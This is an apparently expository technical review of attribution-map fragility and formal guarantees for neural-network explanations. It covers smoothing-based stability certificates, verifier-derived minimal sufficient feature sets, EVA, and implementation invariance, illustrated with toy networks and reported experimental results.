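An attribution map can change completely even when the picture looks the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and searched for small changes that would alter the map but keep the predicted class. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one photograph, they moved the highest scores from a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still predicted the same class.

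On average, even random changes of that size left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. This held for input gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a baseline input.

Stability certificates are a response to this finding. They prove that no change below a certain size can alter a map by much.

### Bounds on the whole map

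*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) gave the first such certificate. The certificate bounds the top-K overlap, the number of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that are still among the $K$ highest after the image changes. The size of a change, $\rho$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

The proof uses randomized smoothing. It replaces each pixel's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the average score over copies of the image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Two nearby images have mostly the same noisy copies, so the average can't change abruptly. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $p$ a pixel's average score, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $\rho/\sigma$. A pixel with average $p$ therefore stays at least level with a pixel with average $q$ if

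$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge q$$

The factor of 2 is needed because the first score can fall while the second rises. With $\sigma=0.15$, $\rho=0.03$ and $p=0.9$, the left-hand side is 0.81, so no pixel with an average of 0.81 or less can overtake the first. Levine and colleagues prove that if the $i$-th highest pixel passes this test against the $(2K-i)$-th highest, at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels remain in the top $K$.

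The bound was useless for ordinary SmoothGrad. With the usual 50 noisy copies, two scores must differ by 0.79 just to account for sampling error, and they can differ by at most 1. Using 8,192 copies reduced the error but still gave poor bounds. Levine and colleagues got useful bounds on ImageNet only by replacing each copy's highest scores with ones and the rest with zeros before averaging, which discards the sizes of the scores.

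Anani and colleagues review the certificates that followed. Liu and colleagues tightened the overlap bound in 2022 and extended it to other ways of measuring the change in the image. Others bounded the stability of the ranking, or the distance between the maps before and after a change. All of these certificates give a single number for the whole image, so a guaranteed overlap of at least 80%, for example, doesn't show which pixels make up the stable 80%.

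### Certifying one pixel at a time

Anani and colleagues instead certify each pixel's label, "important" or "unimportant", by a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image. In each copy, the top $K$% of pixels count as important. The method certifies a pixel's majority label if a statistical test shows that that label's share of all possible noisy copies exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise abstains.

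The certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

This follows from the same limit on how fast an average can change. A share above $\tau$ cannot fall to one half unless the image changes by at least $R$. With the default settings of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is $0.15 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.15 \times 0.674$, or about 0.10.

The model that outputs the larger of $a$ and $b$ illustrates what the radius means. The attribution method is the gradient, and $K$ is 50%, so one of the two features is important. At $a=3$, $b=1$, noise almost never makes $b$ larger than $a$, and the method certifies both labels. At $a=3$, $b=2.99$, $a$ is larger in only about 52% of noisy copies, so the method abstains. The share reaches 75% when $a$ exceeds $b$ by 0.143. An input with that gap is 0.101 from the nearest point where $a=b$ and the gradient switches, and this distance equals the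 certified radius.

A pixel needs more than 75 matching votes out of 100, because the 100 copies are only a sample. For one pixel, 99.9% confidence that the true share exceeds 0.75 takes at least 89 matching votes. To cover all 50,176 pixels of an image at once, a simple correction raises this to 96. With $\tau=0.95$, even a unanimous vote isn't enough, since a label with a true share of exactly 0.95 would win all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, which is more than the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence allows. Anani and colleagues found no certified pixels for any method at that setting.

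The theorem is also slightly too strong as written. It has the method's output for a certified pixel staying the same throughout the radius, but the proof only shows that the majority label does. If $a$ exceeds $b$ by 0.15 in the toy model, $a$ wins in 76% of copies. After a change of length 0.10 towards the switching point, it wins in about 52%. If the method were run again, it would then abstain, though it would not give the opposite label.

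A radius of 0.10 is small for a photograph. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it allows one value to change by about 26 of its 255 levels, or all 150,528 values to change by 0.07 of a level each. A change of one level in every value has a length of 1.5, 15 times the radius. The random changes that scrambled the maps in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments are about 120 times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover the attacks that motivated it. Adding more noise increases the radius but leaves most methods with fewer certified pixels.

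The certificate also does not cover the original scores. A pixel can be unimportant in the map of the clean image and still be certified "important" if it is in the top $K$% for 97 of the 100 noisy copies. With $\sigma=0.15$, the noise typically shifts each colour value by tens of levels, so the votes reflect how the network handles visibly grainy pictures.

### Twelve methods on five classifiers

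Anani and colleagues applied this procedure to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, four convolutional networks and one vision transformer. They tested ten of the methods on the transformer. The 100 images they used were ones that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. They computed maps at the input pixels and at the network's final spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse final-layer maps to the size of the image.

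They measured the share of pixels that received either label, then ran the grid pointing game and a deletion test using only the certified important pixels. The game used 2 by 2 mosaics, so the chance score is 25%. The table summarises the results for ResNet-18, a convolutional network. RISE scores pixels by covering the image with random masks, and LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers.

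| Map | Share of pixels certified | Certified localization | Drop in confidence after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, at the input | Highest at the input | Nearly perfect at $K=10\%$ | Among the steepest |
| LRP, at the input | Second highest | Nearly perfect at $K=10\%$ | Among the steepest |
| GradCAM, at the input | Low | Close to chance | Smallest |
| Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, at the final layer | Highest at the final layer | Close to chance | Steep |

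At the final layer, the two methods in the last row produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. Noise barely affected the pattern, so nearly all its pixels were certifiable, and deleting them sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues suggest that deleting pixels in a grid disrupts the prediction even though the grid doesn't identify the relevant regions, which fits the near-random localization. Someone who looked only at the certificate and the deletion curve would miss this problem and conclude that the maps were stable and faithful.

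Maps can also localize well without being stable. Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels at the input, but the few important ones fell mostly in the right cell.

The share of certified pixels can also be misleading when $K$ is small. If a method gives each copy new random scores and $K$ is 5%, each pixel is unimportant in 95% of the copies, so with enough copies every pixel is certified "unimportant". A high share may therefore mean only that a few pixels can rank at the top of any one copy. The share certified as *important* is more informative, because it would be zero for the random scores.

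RISE and LRP had the best balance of the three measures. RISE takes a lot of computation, though. Each map used 6,000 random masks, so 100 noisy copies of one picture required 600,000 runs of the network.

### A map that ignores the image

Suppose a program returns the same map for every picture and every network, with scores that fall steadily from the centre to the edges. All the noisy copies then have identical maps, so every pixel gets the same label 100 times out of 100, and the method certifies the whole map for any $K$. The radius can also be made arbitrarily large, because increasing $\sigma$ does not change the map. A program that never examines the network therefore matches or beats RISE on the share of certified pixels at every radius.

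The proof is still correct, because the theorem of Levine and colleagues holds for any function that turns an image into scores between 0 and 1. Anani and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method works with any black-box attribution method. But a proof that assumes nothing about how the scores are connected to the network can't show that they are connected. Similarly, the review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) says that minimising an explanation's sensitivity to the input during training, with no other requirement, leads to a constant, trivial explanation.

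The fixed map would fail some other tests. It would score exactly at chance for localization on a 2 by 2 mosaic, and randomizing the network's parameters would not change it. It might pass a deletion test, because photographers usually put the subject near the centre, so removing the central pixels would often lower the network's confidence.

A constant map can be correct, however. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input and describes the model's response exactly. The same map could therefore have identical certificates for that model and for another network where it is meaningless.

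### When should a faithful map change?

The fixed map shows that stability isn't enough for faithfulness, but stability might still be necessary. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two tissue images look identical and the network calls both malignant, but their maps highlight different regions, the doctor has good reason to distrust the maps. Under the prediction assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, similar decisions on similar inputs imply similar reasoning, so at least one of the maps must be wrong.

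That inference fails if the network really does respond differently to the two images. Ghorbani and colleagues say this themselves: the gradient correctly reports the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and the maps differ because the network is fragile. In the toy model, moving from $a=3$, $b=2.99$ to $a=2.99$, $b=3$ leaves the output at 3. The exact scores, with a zero baseline where the method needs one, behave quite differently:

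| Method | Scores at (3, 2.99) | Scores at (2.99, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| SHAP | 1.505 and 1.495 | 1.495 and 1.505 |

All six pairs are correct. A gradient map that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of the inputs, but the SHAP values should stay nearly the same.

For some purposes, a useful map has to change abruptly at some inputs. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) considers attributions that point users towards a change that would get them the result they want. It proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can do this for every input and also vary continuously with the input.

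A model with one feature and the output $|x|$ illustrates the problem. Suppose a user wants an output of at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 1. From $x=0.1$, only an increase works, and from $x=-0.1$, only a decrease does. A continuous score that is positive on one side of $x=0$ and negative on the other must be zero at $x=0$. A score of zero means no change, even though moving by 1 in either direction would work.

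Smoothing still has a reasonable justification. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) points out that a network's derivative may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, which makes the gradient at one point less meaningful than the average nearby. This holds in the toy model if the user cares about changes larger than the fluctuations. At $a=3$, $b=2.99$, averaging the gradient over noise of 0.15 gives scores of about 0.52 and 0.48. If one feature rises or falls by 0.1, the smoothed scores predict the change in output with half the mean squared error of the plain gradient.

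Too much smoothing has the opposite effect. At $a=3$, $b=1$, noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives scores of about 0.56 for $a$ and 0.44 for $b$, even though small changes to $b$ don't affect the output.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) found the same pattern on MNIST. As the smoothing radius of SmoothGrad increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the map became steadily less sensitive to changes in the image. Its infidelity, the error in the output changes it predicts, fell and then rose, so the most stable maps were not the most faithful. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that methods such as GradCAM produce smoother but less faithful maps, because they effectively explain a smoother substitute for the network. ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, which a smooth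 map will not show.

A faithful map should change when the quantity it represents changes. If that quantity is the effect of removing a whole patch, a map that shifts after invisible noise is suspect. If it is the gradient, the shift may be accurate and point to a problem in the network. Changing the network then makes more sense than smoothing the map, but the evidence on how to do this is mixed. The 2019 infidelity paper found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, reduced both the sensitivity and the infidelity of every method tested on MNIST. Levine and colleagues also used MNIST but found almost no benefit when they attacked the maps directly, with a top-K overlap of 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it.

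### Stability under the name of faithfulness

Most of this literature treats stability and faithfulness as separate properties. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, instead build stability into the definition. A vision transformer uses attention weights to decide how much information to take from each patch, and people often read these weights as an attribution map. Write $T_k(x)$ for the $k$ patches with the highest weights in image $x$ and $y(x)$ for the predicted class probabilities. Hu and colleagues call the transformer faithful if, for every image $x'$ within a distance $R$ of $x$,

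$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}\ge\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad D\bigl(y(x),y(x')\bigr)\le\gamma$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The top patches must mostly stay the same, and so must the prediction. Neither condition requires the top patches to have any effect on the prediction.

A variant of the fixed map therefore satisfies the definition. Suppose a transformer's attention weights never change and are slightly higher near the centre, while its later layers respond only to a watermark in the corner. If its predictions are stable, the transformer counts as faithful even though it gives the watermark less attention than the centre. Hu and colleagues say that faithfulness also requires completeness, meaning that the explanation covers all the relevant patches, but they leave this out of their definition because they assume attention already has it.

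The method makes the maps stable by adding noise to the image and removing it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, before the transformer receives the image. On attacked ImageNet images, this raised the agreement between the maps and outlines of the objects from 73% to 76% of pixels. This result is evidence of stability and of agreement with people, but not of faithfulness. The deletion tests are more relevant to faithfulness. Erasing the highest-scoring pixels first reduced accuracy faster with the full method than without it, and the average height of the accuracy curve was 15.29 instead of 38.13.

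Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated part of this work without access to the final code. They confirmed the general trends, with agreement rising from 73% to 77% of pixels for the same type of transformer and attribution method. With a second transformer, DeiT, agreement rose from 68% to 79% for the same attribution method but fell from 66% to 60% for raw attention weights. Running times increased more than tenfold in some cases.

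Kurek and colleagues also object to the name, because the definition covers only stability, and "would rather call it a robust ViT". They couldn't verify either of the two theorems they examined as originally stated. The first concerns when the predicted class stays the same. They found a counterexample and fixed the theorem by making an inequality strict. The second states how much noise is enough to guarantee stability. The main inequality in their revised version is the wrong way round. It sets a maximum amount of noise instead of a minimum, so, read literally, it would certify a transformer with no added noise.

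Even a correct theorem would apply only to the combined system of noise, diffusion model and transformer. The stability certificate would not cover the original transformer used on its own.

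## Does a proof that some features suffice show what the model uses?

Unlike a stability certificate, which is about attribution maps, a proof of sufficiency is about the network's prediction. It shows that if the selected features keep their values, no allowed change to the other features can alter the predicted class.

Write $f(x)$ for the predicted class of an image $x$. A set of features $A$ is sufficient at range $\varepsilon$ if, for every image $x'$,

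$$x'_i=x_i\ \text{for all } i\in A\ \text{ and }\ |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all } i\notin A\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x')=f(x)$$

This is the logical definition from the discussion of SHAP values, with a limit on how much the other features can change. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The whole image is always sufficient. If no change within the limit can alter the class, the empty set is also sufficient, which is correct but does not explain the prediction.

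### Freeing one feature at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, find such sets with a verifier, a program that either proves that the class can't change or produces an image for which it does. Their procedure goes through the features in some order, freeing each one along with those still free, and uses the verifier to check whether the class can now change. If the class can't change, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the feature goes back to its original value and joins the explanation.

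Their illustration has nine features, checked in order. The verifier proves that features 1, 2 and 3 can all vary at once without changing the class. Freeing feature 4 as well could change the class, so the procedure keeps it, and then keeps feature 5 for the same reason. It frees features 6 and 7, keeps 8, and frees 9. The explanation is therefore features 4, 5 and 8.

One pass is enough to make the set minimal. When a check fails, the verifier has found an image with a different class. The procedure only frees more features after that, so the same image remains possible and a second check would fail too. Each of these images also shows how a kept feature can help to change the prediction.

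For a handwritten "2", Wu and colleagues found that the explanation included pixels from the empty background as well as the strokes. Turning background pixels on the left white could change the digit into a "0", so the network's answer depends on those pixels being black, but SHAP values with a black baseline are zero for them.

### Three votes

A small network shows what a minimal sufficient set can miss. It adds three inputs, each a vote of 0 or 1, and predicts class 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5. All three votes are 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 1, so any vote not held fixed can fall to 0.

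Suppose the procedure starts with vote 1. Freeing it leaves a sum of at least 2, so the class can't change. Freeing vote 2 as well could lower the sum to 1, so the procedure keeps vote 2. It keeps vote 3 for the same reason and reports {2, 3}. If it starts with vote 2 it reports {1, 3}, and if it starts with vote 3 it reports {1, 2}. All three sets are provably sufficient and minimal, and which one the user gets depends only on the order of checking. But the network added up all three votes, and each contributed 1 to the sum.

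The range matters as much as the order:

| Range $\varepsilon$ | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The empty set |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.75 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| From 0.75 to 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

Wu and colleagues call the freed features irrelevant, but they are irrelevant only while the other features stay fixed. By the standard that Huang and Marques-Silva applied to SHAP values, all three votes are relevant, because each belongs to some minimal set. A simple majority rule over 101 votes, all of them 1, has about $2\times10^{29}$ such sets.

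A valid proof that some features suffice could mislead an auditor. Suppose a classifier predicts "dog" if it detects either a dog's head or a watermark, and a photograph contains both. If the procedure checks the watermark first, it finds that the watermark can vary without changing the prediction, so it reports only the head. The auditor doesn't learn that the watermark alone would also have produced the prediction.

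A simpler check identifies the features that every sufficient set must contain. It lets one feature vary while all the others stay fixed. If the class can change, no set without that feature is sufficient. If it can't, the set of all the other features is sufficient, so at least one minimal set leaves the feature out. In the voting example, the check finds no vote that every sufficient set must contain, so the user would know that the reported pair is one of several.

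Even a complete list of the sufficient sets doesn't determine the internal route. A second network could compute

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=u+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2u+x_3-1)$$

and predict class 1 if $y$ exceeds 0.5. The first unit, $u$, detects whether votes 1 and 2 are both 1, and the second unit uses vote 3 only to break a tie. For votes of 0 or 1, this network makes the same predictions as the first, so it has the same three minimal sets. When all the votes are 1 there is no tie, the second unit is at zero, and vote 3 plays no part. The sets {1, 3} and {2, 3} are still provably sufficient.

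### Larger networks

The main practical obstacle is the number of verifier calls, since an image of a digit has 784 pixels and a single call can take exponential time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that reduces this work in three ways. It first tries to free large groups of pixels at once and halves any group that fails, then checks the rest one by one after the first failure on a single pixel. It also reuses the verifier's earlier case splits, because consecutive queries are nearly the same. Finally, when it searches for an image with a different class, it starts from the image that came closest to changing class in the previous search and changes only the new pixel.

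A verifier with a time limit can also time out. The older procedure then keeps the feature, so the set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. De Palma and colleagues instead define a *verifier-optimal* explanation, which sorts features into three groups: invariants, which the verifier proved can vary together without changing the class; counterfactuals, for which it found a change of class; and unknowns, for which it ran out of time. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and unknowns. Unlike the older procedure, FaVeX lets the unknowns keep varying in later checks, which makes it easier to find a change of class.

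In one example with nine features, the older procedure keeps features 6, 7 and 9, two of them only because of timeouts. The new one marks feature 7 as unknown and puts 6, 8 and 9 in the counterfactual group because it finds a change of class for each, although the older procedure had treated feature 8 as an invariant. So a feature in the counterfactual group isn't necessarily needed for sufficiency. The invariants and unknowns vary along with it, and some of them might be responsible for the change of class.

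The definition also makes the order in which features are checked more important. Once one feature is unknown, proving that another can vary requires proving that both can, and the verifier has already failed on the first. FaVeX will therefore rarely free another feature after its first unknown one. Its explanations were still less than 3% larger on average than the older kind, probably because it first checks the features that are easiest to free.

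The table gives averages for MNIST digits. The first two rows cover the older kind of explanation, and the last two cover verifier-optimal explanations.

| Network | ReLUs | Range $\varepsilon$ | Images | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 10 minutes |
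| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 74 minutes |

On CNN-7, the older kind of explanation took four hours to compute per digit and over seven hours per CIFAR-10 photograph, and it revealed no changes of class in either case. The verifier-optimal explanations revealed an average of 207 counterfactual pixels per digit and took 109 minutes per photograph.

Much of that gain comes from the new definition. Under the same definition, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than the best earlier algorithm on the small networks, but on CNN-7 and CIFAR-10 it took only 5% less time than checking features one by one. An explanation with 457 of 784 pixels is also hard to interpret, though its counterfactual pixels are a smaller group. The two convolutional networks were trained in a way that makes robustness easier to prove, so ordinary networks of that size would probably be harder.

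The experiments also show that the order of checking features affects the size of explanations in trained networks. On traffic signs, with the network of two 50-unit layers, explanations averaged 852 features in the order that Wu and colleagues proposed and 287 in a different order. The images, range and verifier were the same.

### From verified bounds to pixel scores

Researchers have also used verified bounds to give each region a score instead of a yes or no. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, presented EVA as the first attribution method guaranteed to cover a whole set of image changes. It starts from the *adversarial overlap*, the largest lead that any other class can gain over the predicted class $c$ when the image changes within the allowed set $B$. Bound propagation gives an upper limit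 on this lead,

$$\overline{AO}(B)=\max_{c'\ne c}\overline g_{c'}(B)-\underline g_c(B)$$

where $\overline g$ and $\underline g$ are the upper and lower limits on a class score. EVA then holds a region $u$ fixed, computes the limit again for the smaller set $B_u$, and takes the difference as the region's score:

$$\mathrm{EVA}(u)=\overline{AO}(B)-\overline{AO}(B_u)$$

Suppose that in the first voting network, the score of class 1 is the sum of the votes minus 1.5 and the score of class 0 is zero. With all votes free, class 0 can lead by up to 1.5. Holding any one vote at 1 reduces that maximum lead to 0.5, so EVA gives each of the three votes a score of 1. No minimal sufficient set treats the votes equally in this way.

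Both limits are proven, but their difference isn't an upper or lower bound on the true difference. Suppose the true leads are 1.0 with every region free and 0.8 with the region fixed, a difference of 0.2. Limits of 1.5 and 0.9 are valid and give a score of 0.6, but limits of 1.1 and 1.05 are also valid and give 0.05. EVA does prove that a region is a sufficient set if the limit with that region fixed is below zero, because no other class can then overtake the predicted one.

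Loose limits had a large effect on MNIST. When Fel and colleagues replaced plain intervals with a tighter combination of bounding techniques, the average deletion score improved from 0.148 to 0.089. The networks and images hadn't changed, so part of each map reflects the verifier.

Bound propagation was too slow or too loose for ImageNet, so Fel and colleagues combined it with sampling. They changed the image at random many times, recorded the smallest and largest value of each unit in the second-to-last layer of the VGG-16 network, and propagated only those ranges through the rest of the network. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee, because sampling can miss the extremes.

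With so many pixels, random sampling can miss the true extremes by a wide margin. For example, if a unit adds up all 150,528 colour values and each can move by up to $\varepsilon$, its true range extends $150{,}528\,\varepsilon$ in each direction. The sum of independent, uniformly random changes has a standard deviation of only $224\,\varepsilon$, so random samples will rarely cover even 1% of that range. The hybrid had the best insertion score of the 11 methods on ImageNet, but that score is experimental evidence, like any other method's, and no proof supports it.

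### Adding features back

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, want a different guarantee, that adding up to $r$ features to the selection never changes the prediction. They give the example of a fish photograph in which all but the highest-scoring quarter is blacked out. A vision transformer still predicts "goldfish", but it predicts "axolotl" when one more patch is restored. Checking every combination of added features is usually impossible, so Xue et al. change the classifier.

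Their method, multiplicative smoothing, averages the classifier's output over many copies of the image. Each copy keeps a feature with probability $\lambda$ and blacks it out otherwise. Adding a patch to the selection makes a difference only in copies that keep the patch, which are a fraction $\lambda$ of the total. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one added patch can move an average by at most $\lambda$. If the top class has an average probability of $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the prediction is safe for up to

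$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

added features. The gap can't exceed 1, so $\lambda$ must be ½ or less to guarantee even one patch. With $\lambda=1/4$, the most that anyone can prove is two patches. Xue and colleagues divide images into 64 patches and select 16, so at that setting the classifier receives an average of four patches per copy. It is a demanding test, and accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, especially for the ResNet-50 network.

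The proof doesn't require each patch to be masked independently of the others, so Xue and colleagues designed a set of 64 masks over which the average can be computed exactly. Their guarantee therefore has no sampling error, but it covers only the smoothed classifier, and it is conservative. When they attacked 250 images directly, the prediction often stayed the same when they added up to half the patches, though a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed.

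### Measuring how often the prediction survives

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the all-or-nothing guarantee with a rate. If $\alpha$ is the selected set, $x_\alpha$ is the image with everything else blacked out, and $\Delta_r$ contains every set that adds up to $r$ features to $\alpha$, the stability rate is

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'\sim\Delta_r}\bigl[f(x_{\alpha'})=f(x_\alpha)\bigr]$$

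with every set in $\Delta_r$ equally likely. A rate of 1 is the hard guarantee, and anything lower is *soft stability*. To estimate the rate, Jin and colleagues draw random sets and count how often the prediction stays the same. By the same inequality as for sampled SHAP values, Hoeffding's, the estimate is within $t$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

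An error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1 require $\ln 20/0.02\approx149.8$, or 150 draws. In an example from an earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, the prediction stayed "cardoon" in 96.7% of 150 draws when up to four patches reappeared. With 90% confidence, the true rate is therefore at least 86.7%.

The number of draws doesn't depend on the network or the number of patches, and the original classifier needs no smoothing. When 49 of 196 patches are selected, there are about 19 million ways to add at most four more, so 150 runs take far less computation than testing every combination.

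But rare failures can go unnoticed. If one particular patch always changes the prediction, the stability rate can still be 97%, because only about 2.7% of those 19 million sets contain that patch.

Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling version of the hard guarantee. If the prediction stays the same in all 22 draws, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of the sets change it. This is much weaker than the hard guarantee. If the user adds at most one patch, 22 draws would miss a single harmful patch 86% of the time, whereas trying every patch would take only 148 runs.

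A selection can also have a high stability rate and give the wrong answer. In the voting example, with all votes at 1 and missing votes at 0, the empty selection predicts class 0. Adding any single vote still gives class 0, so the empty selection is perfectly stable at $r=1$, even though the network's original prediction is class 1. The stability rate doesn't include agreement with the original prediction, which Xue and colleagues call *consistency* and check separately.

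Jin and colleagues tested five ways of selecting the top 25% of features, on 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets from TweetEval. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than random selection. LIME and SHAP choose patches by hiding parts of the image, which is also how the test works, so their lead may partly reflect that similarity. On text, with the RoBERTa language model, the differences between methods were less clear. The sampled guarantees remained informative for much larger additions of features than the smoothing guarantees, which cover at most $1/(2\lambda)$ added features.

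Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least ½, generally raised the stability rate without much loss of accuracy. A plausible reason, from the theory, is that smoothing weakens abrupt effects that depend on many patches at once. One can write the classifier's output as a sum of terms, each of which contributes only when a certain group of features is present. Smoothing multiplies the term for a group of $k$ features by $\lambda^k$, because all $k$ must survive the random blackout. With $\lambda=0.9$, a term that needs one feature keeps 90% of its size, but a term that needs ten keeps only 35%. The more stable classifier therefore combines its evidence differently from the original.

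### Which changes does the proof cover?

All these guarantees concern the predicted class over a stated set of inputs, which may not match the changes a user has in mind. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, each free pixel can change by up to 0.25, independently of its neighbours. Most of the resulting images contain speckled noise that handwriting wouldn't produce, so the procedure may keep a pixel only because some noise pattern changes the class. The same proof doesn't cover moving a white stroke one pixel to the left, a common variation in handwriting, because this turns pixels along the stroke's edge from black to white, a change of 1.

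Wu and colleagues motivate their method with a model that diagnoses skin conditions. An explanation might highlight only the lesions, even though patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses. A proof that the lesion pixels suffice would rule this out only if the allowed changes included those skin tones. If the tones differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the lesions can be provably sufficient while the diagnosis still depends on skin tone.

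Stability guarantees have a similar gap. They cover only images in which each patch is either unchanged or solid black. If the network predicts "axolotl" after one patch is restored, the explanation may have missed something important, or the network may just respond oddly to an image that is three-quarters black.

Enlarging the allowed set makes the proof cover more realistic changes but also more unrealistic ones, and the sufficient set usually grows to include most of the image. Allowing only realistic pictures would avoid this, but a verifier needs a mathematical description of the allowed set, and for photographs any such description is approximate.

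## Can an explanation pass output tests and miss the route the network took?

Networks P and Q from the first section both output the larger of two inputs. With the inputs renamed, they are

$$\text{P: } y=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{Q: } y=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

At the input (2, 1), with a zero baseline, both networks have exact SHAP values of 1.5 and 0.5. But setting the hidden unit to zero lowers P's output from 2 to 1 and leaves Q's at 2. A certificate for these SHAP values is valid for both networks.

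### Why most attribution methods ignore the wiring

Most methods treat P and Q alike by design. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this property implementation invariance, and made it an axiom when they introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Training can end at either of two equivalent sets of parameters, depending on how it started, and they don't want the explanation to depend on which set it reaches. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that if a method violates the axiom, its scores may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure instead of its decision surface.

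*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy the axiom, and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that don't. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network. At each unit, it multiplies by the ratio of the unit's change in output to its change in input, both measured from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give two equivalent networks on which this goes wrong:

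$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after a ReLU, and few users would want an explanation to depend on that.

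A method that breaks the axiom can still be unfaithful to the network's internal computation. At (2, 1), DeepLIFT gives attributions of 2 and 0 for both P and Q, so it misses the difference that ablation reveals.

For many purposes, only the function matters. A loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision doesn't need to know which hidden units were active. Sundararajan and colleagues say they want to understand a network's input–output behaviour and acknowledge that they haven't addressed the logic it uses. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a stronger position, which follows from the model assumption: an interpretation method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions. By that standard, a report that the hidden unit supplied 1 in P and 0 in Q would be unfaithful, although it is true of both networks.

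The wiring matters once someone changes the network, for example by compressing it or training it further. If the hidden unit's outgoing weight is 10% too large, P's output at (2, 1) rises to 2.1, while Q's stays at 2. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this kind of difference in two-layer linear networks and in simulations of nonlinear ones. They found that robustness to noise in the parameters forced a network's internal representations to fit the task, but neither good generalization nor robustness to noisy inputs did.

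Some internal differences are unimportant. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it doubles the unit's value without changing any output. An ablation test that sets the unit to zero gives the same result before and after this rescaling, but a test that compares activation values detects the difference. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies how far such changes can separate a network's internal geometry from its function.

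### One network, two routes

A single network can also switch routes when its input changes. Q's hidden unit is at zero for the input (2, 1). Removing $x_1$ changes the input to (0, 1), where the hidden unit supplies the whole output of 1. The SHAP value of 0.5 for $x_2$ comes entirely from this case, and so from a route that Q didn't use for the original input.

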